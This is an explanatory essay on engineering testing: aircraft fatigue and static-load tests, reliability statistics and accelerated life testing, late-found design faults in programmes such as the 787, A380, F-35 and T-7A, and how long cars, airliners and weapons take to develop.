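For the 787's fatigue test, Boeing attached the wings, fuselage and tail of a complete airframe to a steel rig. Hydraulic jacks pushed and pulled the structure through the loads of each phase of flight, and the rig pressurised and depressurised the cabin. The 777-9 is now going through the same kind of test, in which most of the simulated flights are short hops in good weather and a few reproduce thunderstorms over mountains, according to Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026).

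Boeing's *787 Quality Information* reports that the 787 test ran from August 2010 to September 2015 and simulated 165,000 flights, 3.75 times the number in the aircraft's design life. The rig averaged about 90 flights a day, while a 787 in service makes about 600 a year, so the test aged the structure more than 50 times as fast as airline use would. It still took five years, though FlightGlobal had reported a plan to finish in three. The test also started 18 months late because of the flaw where the wing joins the body, according to Aerospace Testing International (2015).

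Faster computers haven't made these rigs noticeably faster. The first 777 test began in 1995, and Boeing (1997) announced in March 1997 that the test had completed 120,000 flights. Depending on when in 1995 it began, the rig averaged between about 150 and 270 flights a day, including downtime. The 777-9 rig averages about 160. At that pace, its own 120,000 flights will take just over two years, and in July 2026 it had completed a little more than half of them. Even with better software, jacks still have to bend a large wing and pumps still have to fill a fuselage with air.

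Still, a five-year test doesn't delay an aircraft by five years, because airlines can start flying it before the test ends, as they did with the 787 in 2011. FlightGlobal quotes a Boeing vice-president as saying that the test airframe has to stay well ahead of the busiest aircraft in service in number of flights. It easily did, since by 2024 the busiest 787 had made only about 16,500 flights. The risk is that a crack found late in the test would force the manufacturer to modify aircraft that airlines are already using.

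Boeing says the 787 test found no fatigue in the composite structure and confirmed its earlier models. It published this account while defending the 787 against claims about its structural safety, so it had an interest in presenting the results well. But the test also covered manufacturing faults that a simulation of the design could not have included. Boeing almost stopped delivering 787s between 2020 and 2022 because some joints between parts didn't meet its specifications. Its engineers concluded that the test airframe had the same faults, so Boeing had unknowingly been testing them for five years.

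### Proving that a machine lasts 10,000 hours

Makers of pumps and factory robots usually want to show how long their machines run between failures. How long the tests take depends on whether the machines fail at random or wear out.

Suppose failures are random and happen on average once every M hours, however old the machine is. The chance that a group of machines runs for a total of T hours without any failure is then e^(−T/M). As with the coupons, 95 per cent confidence that the average is at least M allows a worse design at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

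e^(−T/M) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ M ln 20 ≈ 3.00M

For an average of 10,000 hours, the test takes 30,000 machine-hours. A hundred machines can complete it in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

This is the shortest possible test, and it rejects many good designs. A design that averages 20,000 hours between failures, twice the target, has only a 22 per cent chance of running 30,000 hours without one. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, gives longer tests that allow some failures. A test that allows ten takes 169,600 machine-hours, or about ten weeks on 100 machines, and the same design has about a 75 per cent chance of passing it.

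The calculation above can be badly misleading if parts wear out. If a bearing in every machine fails at about 5,000 hours, all 100 machines would pass the 300-hour test and then break down at half the target. If the parts are meant to last 10,000 hours and all wear out at nearly the same age, engineers have to run a machine for 10,000 hours to check. That takes about 14 months of nonstop running, however many machines they have.

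Real parts don't all wear out at the same age, so extra machines help a little by making an early failure more likely to show up. A common way to describe this is the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−(t/η)^β). Here η is the age by which 63 per cent of machines have failed, and β measures how closely the failures cluster around it. If n machines each run for t hours without a failure, 95 per cent confidence in a given η requires

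t ≥ η(3/n)^(1/β)

For η = 10,000 hours, this gives the following test times:

| Pattern of failures | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Random (β = 1) | 300 hours (13 days) | 30 hours |
| Gradual wear (β = 3) | 3,100 hours (4 months) | 1,440 hours (2 months) |
| Closely clustered wear (β = 10) | 7,000 hours (10 months) | 5,600 hours (8 months) |
| All at the same age | 10,000 hours (14 months) | 10,000 hours (14 months) |

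When wear failures cluster closely in time, testing ten times as many machines shortens the test by only about two months. Engineers also need to know β in advance. According to NIST, they can often take it from past tests of similar products, but estimating it from scratch usually requires at least ten failures. For a new mechanism, engineers may have to run machines to failure before they can plan a shorter test.

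### Heat and overload

Engineers can shorten the wait by using a product more often or under harsher conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week, but about ten months at 16 loads a day. Fatigue rigs likewise save time by leaving out the hours of steady cruising.

Leaving out idle time works only if nothing important happens during it. Meeker later listed ignoring idle time as a common pitfall of such tests. Batteries, for example, age while a car is parked as well as while it is charging or driving. If an owner would charge a battery 1,500 times in 15 years, a laboratory charging it four times a day could finish in about a year, but the battery would have had only one year of the aging that happens regardless of use.

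Heat can speed up the chemical reactions behind this kind of ageing. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster a reaction runs at the test temperature than in normal use:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat. Escobar and Meeker apply the formula to an electronic part held together by adhesive, which normally operates at 50°C. With an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, a test at 120°C gives

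AF = exp[(0.5 / 0.00008617) × (1/323.15 − 1/393.15)] ≈ 24.5

A test covering ten years of use would then take about five months. However, experience with this part suggested only that the activation energy was between 0.4 and 0.6, which puts the factor between 12.9 and 46.4. If the true value is 0.4, the five-month test covers little more than five years of use.

An accelerated test also speeds up some kinds of damage more than others. Suppose that at 50°C a part's seal would fail after 10 years and its adhesive after 20, with activation energies of 0.4 and 0.6 eV. At 120°C, the seal would fail after about nine months and the adhesive after about five. Engineers who stop the test at the first failure will improve the adhesive, but customers' parts will still fail after 10 years because of the seal.

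Harsh test conditions can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use. An extreme load may permanently bend metal that would only flex in service, and enough heat can melt a plastic instead of ageing it. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at two currents and six temperatures. In the harshest combination, 130°C and twice the normal current, the diodes began to fail in a new way. When engineers first included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the diodes would last in normal use. In another case, a company spent a lot of money eliminating a fault that only the test conditions could have produced.

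How far engineers can safely speed up a test depends on how well they understand the way the product fails. R. A. Evans, a reliability specialist quoted by Escobar and Meeker, thought speeding up a test by a factor of 10 was reasonable but said that much larger factors "tend to be figments of the imagination". Yet NIST describes microchip tests sped up by factors of several hundred to several thousand. Chip makers can use such large factors because they have measured them in earlier tests of the same kind of failure. A company with a new material or mechanism has no such measurements, so it has to use smaller factors and run longer tests.

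### Contaminated metal in a jet engine

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan powers many Airbus A320neo-family aircraft. Some of its fast-spinning disks are made from metal powder compressed into a solid. A contaminating particle in the powder can start a fatigue crack. An engine casing can catch a broken blade but often can't stop a piece of disk, so airlines have to retire each disk after a fixed number of flights, long before engineers expect it to crack.

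In December 2022, a compressor rotor in one of these engines broke apart and the crew aborted the take-off. AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections* reports that the powder problem first became known in March 2020, on an older engine called the V2500. US regulators had already ordered inspections of some turbine disks, but analysis of the 2022 failure showed that more parts were at risk. In its directive, FAA (2024) warned that the affected parts could fail "significantly earlier than previously determined" and ordered ultrasonic inspections for cracks and early replacement of five types of part.

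AirInsight reported that about 650 A320neo-family aircraft would be grounded for engine work in the first half of 2024. In August 2026, airlines were returning the jets to service but still had high engine costs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026).

More testing during development would almost certainly not have caught the fault, because the engines that Pratt & Whitney tested for approval didn't contain the suspect powder. The FAA approved the engine in December 2014, and the powder dates from November 2015 to September 2021. The 787's test airframe, by contrast, happened to share the faults of later aircraft.

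A simulation would also have missed it, because calculating a disk's life requires an assumption about the flaws in the metal. If engineers had assumed the powder was clean, even a perfect model of crack growth would have predicted a long life. Once they knew about the contamination, they could calculate shorter limits.

Engineers had the best chance of finding the problem during production, but rare flaws are hard to find by sampling. If one disk in 1,000 contained a harmful particle, they would have to test about 3,000 disks to destruction for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Checking the powder itself, or scanning every finished disk, would be more practical, although a particle in a new disk is harder to detect than the crack it later causes.

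Good production records limited how many parts the FAA's directive covered. After airlines and Pratt & Whitney objected to the draft, the FAA exempted parts whose serial numbers the company had traced to powder from before or after the suspect period.

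## Problems found late in digitally designed aircraft

Contaminated metal can cause faults in a well-designed aircraft, but several aircraft designed mainly on computers had faults in the design itself. Engineers found these only when a complete airframe was in a test rig or in flight, so they had to alter finished hardware to correct them.

These faults have four kinds of cause. A model can misrepresent the physics, for instance how load passes through a joint. It can have the right equations but the wrong inputs, such as an overestimated strength. It can leave out an effect. Finally, each team's model can be sound but inconsistent with the others. Better coordination can fix this last problem without physical tests, but companies usually discover the other three through such tests.

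### The 787's wing joint

In June 2009 Boeing's 787 was almost two years late, and the company planned to fly it by the end of the month. Boeing had already destroyed a full-size section of the composite wing in a test in November 2008, according to MIT Technology Review. At Everett, near Seattle, engineers were bending the wings of a complete airframe, ZY997, upwards in a rig.

Bending a wing upwards squeezes its upper skin lengthwise. On each side of the 787, 17 stringers stiffen that skin. Each stringer ends in a widened cap at the side of the fuselage, where titanium fasteners have to pass its load to a matching stringer in the centre wing box, the part of the wing structure that runs through the fuselage.

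To be certified, the structure had to carry 1.5 times limit load. Just above limit load, strain gauge readings from this joint didn't match Boeing's finite element model. The fasteners weren't transferring the load as the designers had intended, so stress built up at the stringer ends. Layers of the composite separated there, and the ends peeled away from the skin. The Seattle Times, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review, reported damage at all 17 stringer ends on each wing and also inside the fuselage.

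Boeing at first thought it could still fly the prototype within restricted limits, and its executives said at the Paris air show in mid-June that the date had not changed. On 19 June, more detailed analysis showed that those limits would be too tight for useful flight tests. Boeing announced the postponement four days later. Scott Fancher, who ran the programme, described the affected area as "a few square inches", according to FlightGlobal.

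The repair moved load out of the skin. Mechanics cut a U shape into the end of each upper stringer to reduce the load it took up, and fastened new parts that carried more of the load into the titanium fittings. They did this at 34 places, 17 on each side. AIN's *Boeing Decides on 787 Fix, but Still Can’t Commit to Timetable* (2009) reported on 22 July that the engineers had settled on the principle but hadn't yet decided how to carry it out. They retested ZY997 on 30 November. Finding a remedy took about two months from the earlier test, and detailing, making, installing and testing it took another four.

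The 787 first flew on 15 December 2009, five and a half months after Boeing's earlier target date. The static test airframe, ZY997, reached ultimate load on 28 March 2010 with its wings bent up about 7.6 metres.

Published accounts differ on the dates. MIT Technology Review dates the limit-load test to April, while a 2026 article in Aerospace Testing International has the layers separating in May. FlightGlobal's timeline may explain the difference. It lists a test on 21 April that reached 120 to 130 per cent of limit load, then further tests in late May that produced the odd strain readings and the damage. It does not establish whether the April test had started the damage.

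Accounts also differ on what Boeing said had gone wrong. According to Aerospace Testing International, the company blamed manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design. But in its announcement, Boeing (2009) said the problem was not related to its choice of materials or to "the assembly and installation work of our team", and called such modifications "not uncommon" in new aircraft. AIN's *Patience with 787 Delays Running Thin* (2009) attributed the delay to computer models that had failed to predict the stress. The repair supports that explanation, because it changed the design and not the factory process.

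This fault fits best under "wrong physics", though Boeing hasn't published enough to be sure. The model may have been too coarse around the stringer ends, or it may have divided the load among the fasteners incorrectly. The damage came from the kind of force that pulls plies apart, which the US military's composites handbook warns about. Boeing also ran more than 100,000 smaller tests on the 787 without finding the fault, presumably because none reproduced the whole joint under the right combination of loads.

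About a year before the problem with the joint emerged, Boeing had found that the composite spars in the same aircraft's centre wing box buckled more easily than metal ones. FlightGlobal reports that designers had originally made the spars thick enough but thinned them as the aircraft gained weight. Suppliers had already built the boxes, so Boeing added stiffeners to six airframes, which cancelled the weight saving. A source in the programme said the company had adopted many such weight reductions without enough test data to support them. The problem therefore seems to have come more from wrong inputs to the simulations than from wrong physics in them.

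Nobody has published a separate cost for the joint. In July 2009 a Barclays analyst estimated the whole programme's overrun at close to $11 billion, but most of that came from earlier delays.

### Breaking just short of the target

Two other airliners failed their ultimate-load tests by much less. In February 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 test airframe broke between the engines at 1.45 times limit load, 3 per cent below the required 1.5. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and showed by calculation that this was enough.

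The Boeing 777X, a new version of the 777 with composite wings, came even closer in September 2019. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a reprint from the Seattle Times, describes wings bent up more than 28 feet, about three times as far as in normal flight, while the nose and tail were pulled down, compressing the underside of the body. At 1.48 times limit load, the aluminium skin just behind the wheel well buckled and tore. Boeing had pressurised the cabin beyond normal levels, although such tests typically don't require it, and the escaping air ripped the fuselage partway up its side and blew out a passenger door.

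The airframe was damaged beyond repair, but an engineer at the FAA told the newspaper that the test barely counted as a failure. Boeing had measurements up to 99 per cent of the target. It could compare them with its model, reinforce the weak spot and prove the last 1 per cent by analysis. Boeing said the rupture did not add to the delay that engine problems had already caused, and the aircraft flew four months after the test.

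Near misses like these don't show that the models were bad. Suppose an airframe has ten critical places, each with a predicted strength 3 per cent above the requirement, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Each place then has a 7 per cent chance of breaking too early. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50 per cent

A margin of 6 per cent at each place reduces the chance to about 1 in 75, but the airline then carries the extra metal on every flight for decades. A manufacturer with an accurate model and a strict weight target may reasonably accept some risk of a break just below ultimate load. That reasoning does not cover the 787 joint, which failed at roughly two thirds of the load it had to carry.

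### The A380's wiring

The most expensive mistake on the A380 was in its wiring and involved no difficult physics. Each aircraft contains about 530 kilometres of wiring, which Airbus's factories installed in fuselage sections before shipping the sections to Toulouse for assembly. The Hamburg team designed its wiring in version 4 of the CATIA program, while colleagues in France had moved to version 5. Models didn't transfer cleanly between the two versions, so a change made by one team might not reach the other. Engineers had also switched some cables from copper to aluminium, which can't bend as tightly.

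The Airbus A380's cables fitted in the digital design, but during assembly in Toulouse many were too short to reach their connectors. Airbus sent hundreds of workers from Germany to pull out wiring and refit it by hand, and moved later aircraft to a common set of design tools. Singapore Airlines received the first A380 in October 2007 rather than the first half of 2006, and later deliveries slipped by about two years. Airbus's parent company, EADS, estimated in 2006 that the delays would reduce its profits by €4.8 billion by 2010.

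Digital models are normally best at checking whether parts fit. Airbus lost this benefit because its designers, unlike Boeing's on the 777, didn't all share one current model.

### Engine parts on the 777X

In August 2024 Boeing inspected a 777X after a test flight and found a broken thrust link, a heavy strut that carries an engine's thrust to the wing. It then found cracks in the same part on other test aircraft and grounded the test fleet until January 2025. Each engine has two links, so the engine stays attached if one breaks. Boeing hasn't explained what its models had predicted for the part or why it cracked.

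A second part, a seal between the front and rear sections of the GE9X engine, has since worn faster than its maker expected. *The Largest Commercial Jet Engine On Earth Also Has Large And Unique Problems* (Gracias, 2026) lists it alongside the thrust link. GE Aerospace announced in April 2026 that it had found the root cause, and it began shipping engines with a redesigned seal in the third quarter. Its finance chief said the fault wouldn't delay the aircraft, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*. Boeing can use the old seal for the certification work now under way.

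The 777X is still not certified. In 2019 Boeing expected to deliver the first one in 2021. By July 2026 it had permission for the next phase of certification flights and still expected a first delivery in 2027 (Boeing, 2026). In September its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, warned that some tests might slip into 2027 (*Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X*, 2026). In November, ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* reported that Lufthansa expected its first aircraft in the second quarter of 2027. Emirates expected its first at the end of that year (*Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*).

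Boeing (2025) put the cost of the delay from 2026 to 2027 at $4.9 billion. The total excess cost has passed $15 billion, according to Aviación al Día's *Boeing delays first 777X delivery until 2027* (2025). Only part of this can come from faults that simulation missed. Ortberg attributed the 2025 delay to certification rather than any new technical problem, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). The FAA has examined Boeing's work much more closely since the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

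### Building the F-35 before testing it

A fault found late costs more to fix if the factory has already built many of the aircraft. The Pentagon ordered the first production F-35 fighters from Lockheed Martin in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun, and developmental flight tests continued until 2018. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". He said the planners had been too optimistic in expecting that, with modern design tools and simulations, flight tests would reveal few problems.

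Tests of the F-35 found many problems. In 2011 the F-35C, the version for aircraft carriers, failed to catch the arresting cable in all eight attempts on a test runway. Its hook hangs only about two metres behind the main wheels, so the cable has little time to bounce back up after the wheels press it flat. Lockheed Martin had relied on an inaccurate model of the cable's motion. Engineers reshaped the hook and held it down more firmly, and the aircraft landed successfully at sea in November 2014.

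GAO reported in 2013 that the Pentagon expected to spend about $1.7 billion on correcting F-35s from the first ten production lots. That was less than half a per cent of the roughly $390 billion it then planned to spend on developing and buying the fleet. Waiting for the end of testing would also have cost money, since the services would have had to keep older fighters flying for longer. The repair bill excludes the other costs of the delays, so it isn't enough to settle whether starting production before testing ended was a mistake.

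### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet that Boeing developed with Saab to train US Air Force pilots, was meant to prove the value of digital design. The companies took about three years to go from design to first flight, which took place in December 2016. Boeing won the contract in September 2018.

But the aircraft that flew in 2016 was a company prototype. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the two prototypes as "substantially different" from the five development aircraft the Air Force ordered. The office won't use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation. The first of the five development aircraft flew in June 2023, so the three years are the time the partners took to fly a demonstrator.

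Flight tests then revealed wing rock, in which an aircraft flying slowly with its nose high rolls from side to side by itself. Air separates from one wing and then the other, and the changing forces keep the motion going. Airflow programs are least reliable in separated flow, so unexpected behaviour was likely there. Engineers could treat the problem by changing the flight-control software instead of the wing. That is cheaper than new hardware, but each change needs more flights. In late 2025 testers were still working on the aircraft's behaviour at high angles of attack, and DOT&E warned that the remaining tests could lead to further software changes.

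The ejection system has taken longer. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy, a rocket pushes the seat out, and a parachute separates the pilot from it. Tests on a rocket sled exposed trouble at each step, which Breaking Defense describes in its summary of a May 2023 GAO report. Pressure from the cord created a risk of concussion in 20 per cent of ejections, when the limit was 5 per cent. Large pieces of canopy stuck to the dummies on the way out, and could have injured a pilot or made the seat spin. The forces when the parachute opened were also too high.

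Light pilots were the hardest to protect. The rocket pushes equally hard whoever sits in the seat, so a lighter pilot accelerates faster. If the seat and its equipment weigh 80 kilograms, a 50-kilogram pilot undergoes about 46 per cent more acceleration than a 110-kilogram one:

(80 + 110)/(80 + 50) ≈ 1.46

Boeing knew about this effect, and the Air Force had required the wider range of body weights from the start. The canopy's breakup is harder to calculate because it depends on how a sheet of plastic shatters and where each piece flies. Boeing hasn't published its predictions, so it isn't clear whether its engineers modelled the breakup badly or hardly at all.

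Using less explosive in the cord greatly reduced the pressure, and GAO expected relatively minor changes to make the system safe, but proving the fixes took years. Each sled run lasts seconds, yet more than 15 months passed between a test in late 2021 and the next successful one in February 2023, while Boeing changed the design. The final sled test, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots, did not take place until the autumn of 2026, according to *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026).

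In May 2023 Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, said that digital design had been "over-hyped". Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reports that he thought digital engineering was much more efficient than moving documents around, but didn't help engineers know how a design unlike any earlier one would work. He said they had to test such a design "just as we always had". Boeing's statement in the same article was about the ejection system and didn't directly answer Kendall's criticism. It said that evaluating "findings and discovery" during tests is standard practice on a new aircraft.

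Kendall and Boeing both have a point, but Kendall's was too sweeping. Engineers can predict a good deal about a new wing in cruise, for example. Boeing's reply would be more convincing if its schedule had left room for discoveries, but GAO found little or no margin in it for failed tests or extra software. The same month, Jim Young, who ran the ejection-system work, said the prototype flights had given Boeing confidence that the next round of flight tests would bring no "major surprises". The decision to start initial production, then due in February 2025, later moved to April 2026.

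GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) expects most development testing to end in April 2028 and the lower-priority part in May 2029. The Air Force has set the decision on full-rate production for January 2029, 12 years after the first flight and more than three years after the original deadline of September 2025. Some pilots may get the aircraft sooner, since *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reports that it could formally enter service in 2027.

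Boeing had lost about $1.1 billion on the contract by May 2023. The Air Force had spent another $300 million keeping some of its old T-38 trainers flying, and planned to spend about $750 million extending their lives.

### Sorting the causes

The table gives the most likely cause of each fault. Where the manufacturer has published little, the label is a judgement.

| Fault | Likely cause | Consequence |
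|---|---|---|
| 787 wing joint | Wrong physics: load at the stringer ends | First flight 5½ months late |
| 787 centre spars | Wrong inputs: too little data behind a thinner design | Stiffeners on six airframes |
| A380 wiring | Poor coordination | About two years, €4.8 billion |
| A380 wing, 777X fuselage | Small errors in physics or inputs | Local reinforcement |
| 777X thrust link | Unpublished | Test flights stopped for about five months |
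| GE9X seal | Wrong physics or inputs: wear | Redesigned part |
| F-35 hook | Wrong physics: motion of the cable | Redesign, three years to a landing at sea |
| T-7A wing rock | Wrong physics: separated flow | New software and more flights |
| T-7A ejection system | Perhaps never modelled in enough detail | Years of sled tests |

The wiring is the only clear case of poor coordination, but it cost far more than the broken wing on the same aircraft. Most of the other problems involve composites peeling apart, air separating from a wing, plastic shattering or slow wear, all of which engineers still find hard to calculate. More computing power would help with some of these problems, such as a joint that the model represented too coarsely. For the rest, engineers would first need measurements showing that the model was wrong.

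### How much to blame on digital design

These cases can't show that digital design causes late faults, or even that it fails to reduce them, because journalists and auditors write mostly about programmes in trouble. A fair comparison would need a count of late faults in all new aircraft before and after the change to digital design, and nobody seems to have published one.

Older aircraft also had faults that were found late. In July 1969 a wing of the Lockheed C-5A, a giant military transport, failed in a ground test at 1.28 times limit load. The Air Force replaced the wings of the whole fleet in the 1980s, at a cost of more than a billion dollars. The designers had cut weight from the wing to meet their targets, the Air Force had bought the aircraft under an ambitious fixed-price contract, and Lockheed was already building production aircraft when the wing failed. All three conditions were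 present long before anyone designed an aircraft entirely on a computer. The Lockheed Electra airliner had an even worse problem. Damaged engine mountings could let its propellers wobble until a wing broke off, and engineers worked this out only after two crashes, in 1959 and 1960.

Contracts and suppliers also explain some of the more recent delays. Boeing gave suppliers around the world much of the 787's design and production, and their unfinished work delayed the aircraft before 2009. The wing joint problem is harder to blame on suppliers. Mitsubishi built the outer wing box and Fuji the centre one, but according to a Seattle Times article reposted by sciencekontent (2009), Boeing was responsible for how the stringers ended at the joint.

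Several of the T-7A's problems would have remained even with a perfect simulation of its ejection seat. Boeing had bid too low for a fixed-price contract, and it disagreed with the Air Force over who should pay for further sled tests. It flew only 42 per cent of 794 planned prototype test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. GAO most recently listed a lack of spare parts among the reasons for delay.

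The original 777 is the obvious example of a digitally designed aircraft that went well. At its launch in 1990, Boeing promised to deliver it in May 1995, and did. In the static test that year, the wings broke at 1.54 times limit load, just above the requirement. But Boeing built those wings from aluminium, which it had used for decades, and spent heavily on ground tests before the first flight. The source who told FlightGlobal about the 787's spars said that the 777 had needed similar design changes, but that Boeing took more risks with the 787 because it was so far over its weight target.

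A new material doesn't always lead to a late structural failure. After the trouble with the A380's wiring, Airbus made its own teams and main suppliers work from a shared digital mock-up for the A350, which has composite wings. The wings passed their ultimate-load test in December 2013, and Airbus delivered the first aircraft a year later. The programme went fairly smoothly, but that delivery was still about 18 months behind the earlier target.

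The damage from a late fault depended heavily on what managers had scheduled around the test. Boeing had planned the 787's first flight for a few weeks after the wing tests in late May, which left no time to repair anything they exposed. The Air Force has again accepted an overlap between testing and production on the T-7A, planning to decide on initial production before the ejection system was fully qualified. GAO warns that this often causes extra costs and delays. The programme office answers that it will buy each batch only after checking set criteria, that the risk of hardware changes is now low, and that the alternative is to keep training pilots in 60-year-old jets.

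## Whether development has become faster

Carmakers develop new models faster than they did in the 1980s, but makers of airliners and weapons do not seem to have sped up. The apparent size of the difference depends on when each company starts and stops counting. Boeing's three-year figure for the T-7A ends at the first flight of a demonstrator. According to *The Second Toyota Paradox*, Chrysler started counting later in the process than Toyota did, which made Chrysler's projects look shorter.

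### Cars

*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) measured the time from the start of work on a car's concept to when the car went on sale. It covered 29 projects at 20 companies, for cars launched between 1980 and 1987. The Japanese projects took 43 months on average, and the American and European ones took about 62. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successful ones, so ordinary projects were probably slower.

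The Japanese cars were simpler on average, which accounts for part of the gap. *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1989) still put the Japanese advantage at about 12 months after adjusting for such differences. Simulation can hardly explain it, because carmakers were only beginning to simulate whole-car crashes when these projects ended. Reuse of old parts can't explain it either, since the American projects reused more. But suppliers did about half of the engineering in the Japanese projects, compared with 15 per cent in the American ones.

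Western companies then narrowed the gap. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, attribute this to changes in the use of suppliers, in project management and in how far the phases of a project overlapped. Some Japanese companies meanwhile shortened the engineering phase, which begins once the design is settled, from about 30 months to about 20, as Fujimoto (1997), in *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving*, reports. (That clock leaves out the early planning, so the 20 months aren't comparable with the earlier 43.)

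McKinsey's *Automotive product development* reports that recent cars took about 24 months from concept to launch at China's new electric-car makers and 40 to 50 months or more elsewhere.

| Cars | Clock starts and stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, launched 1981–85 | Concept work begins; car goes on sale | 43 months |
| American, launched 1984–87 | Same | 62 months |
| European, launched 1980–87 | Same | 63 months |
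| Established carmakers, mid-2020s | Concept; launch | 40–50 months or more |
| New Chinese electric-car makers, mid-2020s | Concept; launch | About 24 months |

If 45 months is typical of established Western carmakers today, they have cut development time by a little over a quarter in forty years and now take about as long as Japanese companies did in the early 1980s, when those companies used hardly any simulation. The comparison is rough, because McKinsey doesn't describe a sample like the one Clark and colleagues used.

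Individual Western programmes have been much faster. GM developed its electric Hummer pickup, which reached customers in December 2021, in about two years. Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026) reports that Renault took 21 months to develop its latest Twingo, a small electric car, and that Volkswagen took 24 months for a model it developed with the Chinese company Xpeng. These are the companies' showpieces, and it isn't always clear when the companies started counting. GM, for instance, designed the Hummer's battery system for a whole range of vehicles, so not all of that work was part of the Hummer programme.

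### Airliners and weapons

Airliner development time is usually measured from the commercial launch, when the manufacturer commits to building the aircraft, to the first delivery to an airline.

| Airliner | Launch | First delivery | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 767 | July 1978 | August 1982 | 49 |
| Boeing 777 | October 1990 | May 1995 | 55 |
| Boeing 787 | April 2004 | September 2011 | 89 |
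| Airbus A350 | December 2006 | December 2014 | 96 |
| Boeing 777X | November 2013 | Expected in the second quarter of 2027 | About 162 |

Manufacturers do varying amounts of design work before a launch, but that could hardly explain a threefold increase. Delays can't explain all of it, because the original schedules didn't get shorter either. When Boeing launched the 787, it promised the first delivery in 2008, about four years later. The 767 had taken the same time, with far less computing. Boeing originally allowed six to seven years for the 777X, although it is a new version of an existing aircraft.

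The number of complete aircraft that manufacturers fly in tests has also changed little. Boeing used six each for the 767 and 787, Airbus used five for the A350, and Boeing began testing the 777X with four.

US weapons take even longer to develop. In July 2026 GAO measured the time from programme start to initial operational capability, when the first military units can use and maintain the new system. The 43 major programmes that had reached this point took 132 months on average. Another 17 expected to take an average of 149 months, and the remaining 15 either gave no date or kept it secret. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed important tests and decisions without moving their delivery dates.

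The difference between 132 and 149 months doesn't prove that weapons development is slowing. Slow programmes stay in the unfinished group longer, which raises that group's average. The figures also cover ships and satellites, and GAO has found that few weapons programmes use the newer digital methods. The figures do show that a large customer with access to the best software can still wait more than a decade.

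The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, was one of the faster programmes. It began with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. By contrast, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Some now have to cut tests to stay on schedule. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the Air Force reduced the planned flights of a hypersonic missile from seven to five, and still has no margin for a serious failure.

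### Making two fifths of a programme a hundred times faster

Suppose simulation speeds up a share p of a programme's duration by a factor of s. If the original programme took one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The whole programme therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If p is 0.4 and s is 100, the result is

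1/(0.6 + 0.004) ≈ 1.7

A 60-month programme would then take about 36 months. Making the same steps infinitely fast would save only another week.

With AI, a designer at GM can turn a hand-drawn sketch into a series of images and a short animation in less than a day, which could once have taken months. That is perhaps a hundred times faster, but it affects one small step. GM's virtual tools for setting up factories save weeks, a smaller gain that may matter more to the launch date if the factory is the last thing to be ready.

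The formula also limits how much of the Chinese lead could be due to simulation. Even infinitely fast simulation could cut development from 60 months to 24, a 2.5-fold acceleration, only if the steps it replaced had taken at least 60 per cent of the original schedule.

Only steps on the critical path count towards p. Clark and colleagues use "critical path" to mean the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. If the crash engineers need 12 months while toolmakers working alongside them need 18, cutting the crash work to one month doesn't bring the launch forward. It does if the toolmakers are waiting for the crash results, as they once were at Karmann.

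Preparing for production is often on the critical path. Nissan's finance chief, Jérémie Papin, put the "incompressible time" between digital models and physical production at about 12 months, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report. If Papin is right, a company that develops cars in 24 months could at most halve that time, even if all the earlier work were instantaneous. This limit may still fall. Renault developed the whole Twingo in less time than Alexander gave in 2009 for building the body presses alone, and its factory in Slovenia began assembling the production line before the final prototypes were finished.

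### Where the saved time went

Carmakers used part of the saving to do more work, such as meeting the growing number of crash rules. Additional versions of a car also take effort, and Clark and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that each extra body style adds 10 to 20 per cent to the basic car's engineering hours.

Prototype counts fit this explanation at least up to 1999, since Thomke's survey found no significant fall by then. Later cases such as the Bolt suggest a reduction, although nobody seems to have repeated the survey. McKinsey estimates that making full use of virtual testing could halve the number of prototypes, but this may save little time if a company builds them all at once, because ten cars may take almost as long as twenty.

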